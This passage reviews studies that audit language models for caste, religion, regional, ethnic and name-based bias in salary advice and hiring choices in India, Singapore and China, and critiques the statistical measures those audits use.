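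In most of these prompts, the model advises the person whose identity is stated rather than judging an applicant for someone else. A low answer harms that person if they then ask for less money. How to interpret a low answer also depends on the question. If a Dalit graduate asks what salary to expect, a low figure could be a prediction that employers will discriminate, but that prediction is a poor reason to recommend a lower counter-offer when the graduate asks what counter-offer to make.

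In one set of prompts, a freelancer asks how much to charge a client whose identity is stated. This is closer to a decision about another person. A higher figure is worse for the client, whereas in the other prompts it is usually better for the person whose identity is stated.

For two identities with answers a and b to the same question, the researchers calculated

gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

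For example, salaries of 1,000,000 and 1,225,000 rupees differ by 20.2 percent. This was also the average gap across the nine models. The table shows their averages, with separate results for caste, religion and region in English:

| Model | All prompts | Caste | Religion | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 10.5% | 17.2% | 16.0% |
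| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 19.4% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 29.4% | 28.4% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 40.4% |

Sarvam, the only model in the test from an Indian developer, had the largest gaps. Gaps also varied by language. DeepSeek's average gap rose from 26.7 percent in English to 38.7 percent in Hinglish, while Claude Haiku's fell from 14.3 to 9.3 percent.

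None of these results shows which group received the lower figure. For religion, Claude Haiku gave Jains higher figures than average and Muslims, Christians and Sikhs lower ones, while Claude Opus treated the main religions fairly equally. The main comparisons for caste and region were Brahmin–Dalit and Gujarati–Santhali (the Santhals are a tribe of eastern India), but the researchers do not describe a consistent direction across models for either. They found clearer patterns for disability and location. Several models gave lower figures to people with an intellectual disability than to people without a disability, and models often recommended charging clients from large cities more than clients from villages.

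The average also covers every possible pair within each type of identity. The 30 regional groups form 435 pairs and the 24 caste identities form 276, together more than four fifths of all pairs. Most compare groups such as Tamil and Telugu or Rajput and Thakur, not a privileged group with a disadvantaged one. The 20.2 percent therefore does not measure a penalty for Dalits, Muslims or any other group.

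### How large the gap would be without bias

An average of absolute gaps is positive even when a model treats every group the same, because ignoring the sign prevents differences in opposite directions from cancelling out. If two answers vary independently around the same value, and the variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected difference is

average absolute gap = 2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

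A standard deviation of 10 percent gives an average gap of about 11 percent, and one of about 18 percent would produce the whole 20.2 percent without any bias. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so random word choice probably contributed little, but a model can also react arbitrarily to small changes in wording.

The measure also responds weakly to real bias. The next table keeps the 10 percent standard deviation and adds a true gap between two groups:

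| True gap | Average absolute gap | Average with the sign kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 12.0% | 5% |
| 10% | 14.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 20% |

A true penalty of 5 percent raises the absolute measure by less than one point. A model with a real caste penalty and stable answers could therefore get a better result than an unbiased but erratic one, and using more prompts would not fix this.

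The RupeeBias results suggest that general instability accounts for much of the gap. In English, Gemini's average was between 8.1 and 8.7 percent for caste, religion, region and gender. We would expect such similar figures if the model reacted slightly to any change in the opening sentence, whereas equal bias on all four would be a strange coincidence. Its average for city or village was higher, at 13.0 percent, and is more likely to include a real effect of location.

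### Whether the groups keep the same order

Nair and colleagues partly address this objection with Kendall's W, a measure of how consistently the identities keep the same order across prompts. For each combination of profile and question wording, they ranked the castes by the figure the model gave them. With m rankings of n castes,

W = 12S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here S is the sum of the squared differences between each caste's total rank and the average total, so it measures how far apart the totals are. If every ranking is the same, W is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the totals are similar and W averages 1/m. The starting-salary questions give 54 rankings, so chance alone would produce a W of about 0.02.

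For caste in English, Claude Opus had a W of 0.27, far above chance. With 54 rankings, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.25 between any two, so some castes tended to receive higher figures, but the order varied a lot. DeepSeek's W was only 0.10. Sarvam's was 0.09 and not significant after correction, so although its average caste gap was three times as large as that of Claude Opus, the gap is weak evidence of a stable caste preference.

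Question wording also affected the caste rankings. For each type of question, the researchers took the lowest correlation between the rankings under any two wordings. Across the models, these minimums averaged 0.31 in English and 0.28 in Hinglish. If asking what salary to "expect" rather than "aim for" changes which castes receive higher figures, an audit that uses only one wording could report a caste preference that another wording would reverse.

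W ignores the size of the differences, so a model that always gave Brahmins one rupee more than Dalits would rank them perfectly consistently. Even a high W also doesn't show why the order repeats. The prompts say "I am a Dalit" but "I belong to the Brahmin caste", so a model could be reacting to the phrasing instead of the caste.

A placebo comparison would help with both the instability and the phrasing. The auditor could replace the caste statements with 24 irrelevant ones, such as "My flat number is 14", and rerun the same profiles and questions. If the absolute gaps and W were as large as for caste, the original results would give little evidence of caste bias. Stating the same caste in several ways, such as "I am a Dalit" and "I belong to the Dalit community", would show how much phrasing alone matters.

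The final comparison should show which group receives more, as well as the size of the gap. RupeeBias includes a measure that does this for its main pairs by subtracting one group's average answer from the other's. Suppose Brahmins receive 4 percent more than Dalits on average, while 95 percent of placebo pairs differ by less than 2 percent in either direction. The caste gap would then be larger than the gaps irrelevant wording usually produces, and it would clearly favor Brahmins.

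The same placebo would help interpret attempts to reduce bias. When the researchers told models to be fair and unbiased, Sarvam's average gap in English starting-salary estimates fell from 46.8 to 34.9 percent. The instruction may have reduced bias or only made the answers steadier. If the gap between flat numbers fell just as much, steadier answers would be the more likely explanation.

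## Ethnicity in Singapore and home province in China

The Indian audits signalled a person's group with a name or a direct statement. But some employers remove names before screening, and in many countries a surname indicates little about the divisions that matter there. Studies from Singapore and China show how the method works with other signals, and which parts of it fail when researchers use it in other countries.

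### An audit without names

*Small Changes, Big Impact* tests whether résumés without names still reveal ethnicity in Singapore, where about 74 percent of residents are Chinese, 14 percent Malay and 9 percent Indian. The researchers collected 100 job descriptions in 20 occupations, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one résumé for each. They asked for slightly too little experience, so that scores would have room to rise as well as fall. They then added a final section with four lines that suggested an ethnic group and a gender. These are four of the 40 versions:

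| Suggested applicant | Languages | School activity | Volunteering | Hobbies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese man | English, Mandarin | Robotics club (hardware lead) | Repairing electronics | Building PCs |
| Malay man | English, Malay | Silat, a martial art | Crowd control at Friday prayers | Gym workouts |
| Indian woman | English, Tamil | Bharatanatyam dance | Teaching dance to girls | Sewing traditional outfits |
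| Caucasian woman | English, German, Dutch | Green Initiative Club (president) | Environmental fundraising | Vegan baking |

Every job has five versions for each of eight groups (four ethnicities and two genders), which makes 4,000 variants. The 100 baseline résumés leave out the whole section.

The signal check gave much better results than the tests of caste recognition from Indian names. Across the models tested, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. In a separate check, 32 working professionals in Singapore saw the same four lines and never mistook one ethnicity for another, although they sometimes answered that they could not tell.

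For Gemini 3 Flash, F1 for ethnicity was 0.97 with all four lines, about the same with only the languages, and 0.13 with none. A model that always answered "Chinese" would score 0.10, so the rest of the résumé revealed almost nothing about ethnicity. Because the researchers always removed the languages last, the test shows that languages are enough to identify ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. Listing crowd control at Friday prayers would probably identify an applicant as Malay even without the languages. Identifying gender depended on the other lines, with F1 rising from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 with activities added and 0.98 with all four lines.

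These figures show what the models can infer when asked. The prompt told them to guess from stereotypes and gave Italian, Spanish and rugby as signs of a Caucasian man, but a model scoring a résumé gets neither the instruction nor the examples.

### Which groups the models favoured

Eighteen models compared each variant with its baseline, in both orders and with ties allowed. A win counted as one point and a tie as half. On average, Chinese variants got 63 percent of the points, Caucasian variants 60 percent, Malay variants 59 percent and Indian variants 58 percent. This ranking was nearly the same in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations.

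All four groups beat the baseline, so the models evidently give more points to a résumé that has the extra section. One of the study's two measures of bias, the distance from an even split, therefore mostly measures the value of having the section at all. The average variant got 60 percent of the points, 10 more than an even split, while the gap between the Chinese and Indian variants was only 5 points. A baseline with a bland section, such as "English" and "reading", would have avoided this problem.

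The models also scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The average gap between the best and worst of the eight groups was 6.3 percentage points. Each group has 500 résumés, and about 30 percent of them reached the top score. If they did so independently of one another, chance alone would typically produce a gap almost as large, about 6 points.

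The agreement between models is stronger evidence. Kendall's W for the models' rankings of the groups was between 0.42 and 0.73, while unrelated rankings from 18 models would average about 0.06. Chinese men ranked first most often. When the models gave scores, men ranked about one place above women in every ethnic group.

The models may have agreed because they all reacted to the same flaw in the materials. Seven of the ten Chinese versions mention a leadership role, such as captain, president or sergeant, compared with three or four of the Caucasian versions, one of the Indian versions and none of the Malay versions. A recruiter could reasonably prefer a team captain to a team member. The same versions appear in all 100 jobs, so testing more jobs or more models does not reduce this imbalance.

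The researchers also asked the models to explain each answer in two or three sentences before giving it, which employers may hope makes decisions fairer as well as easier to check. The average gap between the best and worst groups rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 points in the top-score rates. But about as many models improved as got worse, so asking for reasons had no reliable effect.

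### Is Mandarin a signal or a skill?

The researchers reran the comparisons without the leadership roles and hobbies, using résumés that differed from the baseline only in a line listing languages. They tested four of the smaller models on 98 jobs. The Chinese version did best in all four, but the gap between the best and worst languages was 13.3 points for GPT-5-mini and only 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2.

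This is the study's cleanest evidence, because neither the leadership roles nor the number of languages can explain it. The Caucasian versions list three languages, while most of the Chinese ones list two. The result is still open to the objection that Mandarin is useful at work. The researchers left out jobs that explicitly required a language, but a nurse or waiter in Singapore will meet many Mandarin speakers anyway. A model that gives credit for Mandarin may be judging a skill rather than ethnicity.

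GPT-5-mini's results fit that explanation fairly well. The Chinese version got 89 percent of the points against the baseline, and the lowest-scoring language got about 76 percent. The model apparently treats any extra language as a qualification and scores Mandarin highest. The baseline lists no languages, which again makes this hard to interpret.

An auditor could separate the two explanations in several ways:

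1. Compare Mandarin, Malay and Tamil speakers directly with one another instead of with a résumé that lists no language.
2. State in the job description that all work is in English and that other languages bring no advantage. If the model follows the description, a preference based on usefulness should disappear.
3. Add jobs in which Malay or Tamil would be especially useful. A model that judges skills should then favour those speakers.
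4. Give some applicants with Malay activities Mandarin as well. If Mandarin helps them as much as it helps applicants with Chinese activities, the model is probably rewarding the language itself.

A preference based on skill can still do harm. If the job does not need Mandarin, an employer who relies on GPT-5-mini would lose Malay and Indian applicants for no good reason. A test that varies only applicants' names cannot detect this kind of penalty, as the comparison of Indian and British interview transcripts also suggested. But an employer would fix it by changing the job description, which would not remove a penalty for being Malay.

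### Choosing between people from 34 Chinese regions

In China, the signal in the largest study was a stated home region. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, gave six models pairs of people who differed only in which of 34 provincial-level regions they came from. The list includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. There were nine questions about education, work and social life, and each pair appeared in both orders, so every model made

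9 × 34 × 33 = 10,098 choices.

None of the questions asks whom to hire. The three about work give no qualifications and ask which person is more likely to have a certain job, such as cleaner, nurse or lawyer. They measure associations. The table shows how often the models chose a person from each of four regions, averaged over the six models, with official figures for 2024:

| Region | Income per head (yuan) | Total GDP (trillion yuan) | Chosen for low-prestige jobs | Chosen for high-prestige jobs |
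|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 88,366 | 5.4 | 22% | 95% |
| Guangdong | 51,474 | 14.2 | 50% | 81% |
| Henan | 31,552 | 6.4 | 98% | 50% |
| Tibet | 31,358 | 0.3 | 11% | under 1% |

Di and colleagues average the three work questions into one score and compare it with regional statistics. The average correlation was 0.51 with income per head and 0.76 with total GDP. Henan and Tibet have almost the same income per head, but the models chose people from Henan far more often for both kinds of job, so income alone does not explain the models' choices. Henan has many more people, so text about cleaners and text about lawyers probably both mention it more often. The third statistic in the study, the number of broadband subscriptions, also depends heavily on population.

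Another problem with the averaging is that being picked as the likely cleaner raises a region's score as much as being picked as the likely lawyer. Henan scores 75 percent and Shanghai 64 percent, but few applicants would prefer Henan's result.

Two other questions are closer to a hiring decision. In one, the model chooses which of two equally qualified students to recommend for a competitive international exchange. Here the models disagree sharply about Tibet:

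| Model | Tibet, high-prestige jobs | Tibet, exchange place | Beijing, exchange place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0% | 3% | 94% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 97% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 97% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 45% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 12% | 91% |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash never picked the person from Tibet as the likelier lawyer or professor, but they nearly always gave that person the exchange place. They may be favouring students from regions with fewer opportunities. Their associations would have predicted the wrong decision, which is a stronger reason not to infer decisions from associations than the near-zero decision effects for surnames in Chile.

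The other question is which of two people with the same ability and record to trust with an important matter. The models chose the person from Henan in 14 percent of comparisons and the person from neighbouring Shanxi in 72 percent. Incomes in the two provinces are nearly equal, so regional wealth cannot explain the gap. It looks like a stereotype about people from Henan, which an auditor could test for with applications for jobs that involve handling money.

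### What the standard deviation measures

Di and colleagues score each of the 34 regions by the share of comparisons it wins, and measure the severity of bias by the standard deviation of those scores. The standard deviation ranged from 0.21 to 0.30 over all the questions and from 0.23 to 0.29 for those about work. They describe these differences as substantial, but the measure cannot show how strong a preference is.

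The prompts told the models to choose someone even if the two people seemed equal. Suppose a model ranks the regions from 1 to 34 and always chooses the higher-ranked one. The region at rank k then beats the 34 − k regions below it:

score = (34 − k) / 33

The scores are evenly spaced from 1 to 0, and their standard deviation is

√(34 × 35 / 12) / 33 = 0.30

This is also the largest value the measure can take. A forced choice does not record the size of a preference, so the value is the same whether the model rates neighbouring regions 0.01 points or a full point apart. The standard deviation would be about 0.06 if a model chose at random and zero if it always chose the first person. The reported values therefore show that the models rank the regions quite consistently, but even a very slight preference could produce them.

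The study's other experiment does measure the size of the differences between regions. The models rated residents of each region from 1 to 5 on eight traits, and the gaps were often large. GLM-5.2, for example, rated Beijing residents 5.0 for ambition and Tibet residents 2.0. The ratings also show how poorly the choices measure strength. GLM-5.2 had the largest differences between regions in its ratings but the smallest standard deviation in its choices, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the smallest rating differences and one of the two largest standard deviations. The two experiments also used different questions, so the format may not be the only cause of this mismatch.

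Allowing ties would show how often a model prefers one applicant when it isn't forced to choose. If it tied most pairs, the forced choices would show little more than how it breaks ties. But models often tie identical applicants, so the auditor also needs pairs with different qualifications.

An auditor could also vary qualifications to measure the size of a preference. If a model favors an applicant from Shanxi for an accounting job over an otherwise identical applicant from Henan, the auditor could give the Henan applicant more experience until the model chooses each of them equally often. Needing one extra month would indicate a slight preference, while needing three years would mean that home province matters about as much to the model's choice as three years of experience.

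A stated region can also signal ethnicity. A model may treat an applicant from Tibet as Tibetan and one from Xinjiang as Uyghur, so a low score could be due to the region or the presumed ethnicity. Using typical Han Chinese names on some of the applications would help to separate the two effects.

### Mainland and Taiwanese names

*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) again used names as the signal, to test whether models prefer employees from mainland China or Taiwan. Each prompt listed ten popular names from each place in random order, without résumés. It instructed the model to assume that everyone had similar abilities and to choose one employee based on the qualifications that the names suggested. The 11 models tested were released between 2022 and 2025 and are now old.

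Most of the models chose Taiwanese names more than half the time, whether the prompt was in English, simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) or traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan). ChatGLM-2 was the clearest exception. The prompt language did change how often a model gave a usable answer, and English prompts usually produced the most usable answers.

Lyu and colleagues then looked for the cause. A name's frequency in the population made little difference, and for most models its frequency online made little difference either. Most models favoured men's names, and the Taiwanese list contained more of them, but most models still chose Taiwanese names when the lists had equal numbers of men and women.

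Most models switched to favouring the mainland form when the names differed only in script. The researchers tested this with the only three names that were popular in both Taiwan and mainland China and looked different in the two scripts. The original preference therefore seems to depend on which names were on the lists, and probably not on traditional script or Taiwan as such. Some models explained their choices, and they used words such as "talented" more often for Taiwanese names, several of which contain characters with flattering meanings.

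The script test is narrow because it uses only three names, all women's. Age could also explain part of the original result. The mainland list includes names such as Jianguo ("build the country"), which was popular around the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. A model might pass over an employee with such a name because it suggests someone near or past retirement. The tests of popularity, gender, characters and script do not rule this out.

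A résumé audit could separate place from script by writing every name in both:

| | Simplified script | Traditional script |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mainland name | Mainland applicant to a mainland firm | Mainland applicant to a Taiwanese firm |
| Typical Taiwanese name | Taiwanese applicant to a mainland firm | Taiwanese applicant to a Taiwanese firm |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of the names, and comparing the columns would show the effect of the script. The rest of the résumé should use the same script as the name, since a mismatch would look odd. The names should also suit the applicant's age.

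### What to rebuild for each country

The groups tested have to come from the country's own social divisions, because India's official categories mean nothing in Singapore and Singapore's are too broad for India. Even within Singapore, the study's results may not apply to Punjabi or Muslim Indians, since its "Indian" applicants all speak Tamil and many take part in Hindu activities.

The signal has to be something that local applicants put on a résumé. In India this is often a surname, but surnames are a poor guide to home province in China. The 152 popular mainland names in the study by Lyu and colleagues share only 11 surnames. A birthplace, a school or a first job in the province would work better. Surnames also need rare-name controls, languages need a test of their usefulness, and home regions need a check on ethnicity.

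Whether a résumé detail is irrelevant to a job depends on local norms. Mandarin may be a qualification in a Singapore clinic but not in an Indian one, and only people who know the local labour market can judge whether a hobby or a leadership role would impress a recruiter. These people should also check that the groups' résumés are equally impressive apart from the signal. They would then have noticed the missing Malay captains.

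The auditor should write the prompt in the language that employers use. Di and colleagues repeated their trait ratings in English, and the order of the regions changed fairly little, with correlations of at least 0.75 for every model. But the average competence rating given by GLM-5.2 fell by 0.74 points on the five-point scale, enough to move many applicants below a fixed cutoff. They did not repeat the choices in English, so it is unknown whether those would stay the same.

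The matched résumés, the signal check, the swapped order and the statistical tests carry over unchanged. But the auditor has to re-estimate the spread between signals, because ten versions of a hobbies section may vary much more than ten surnames.
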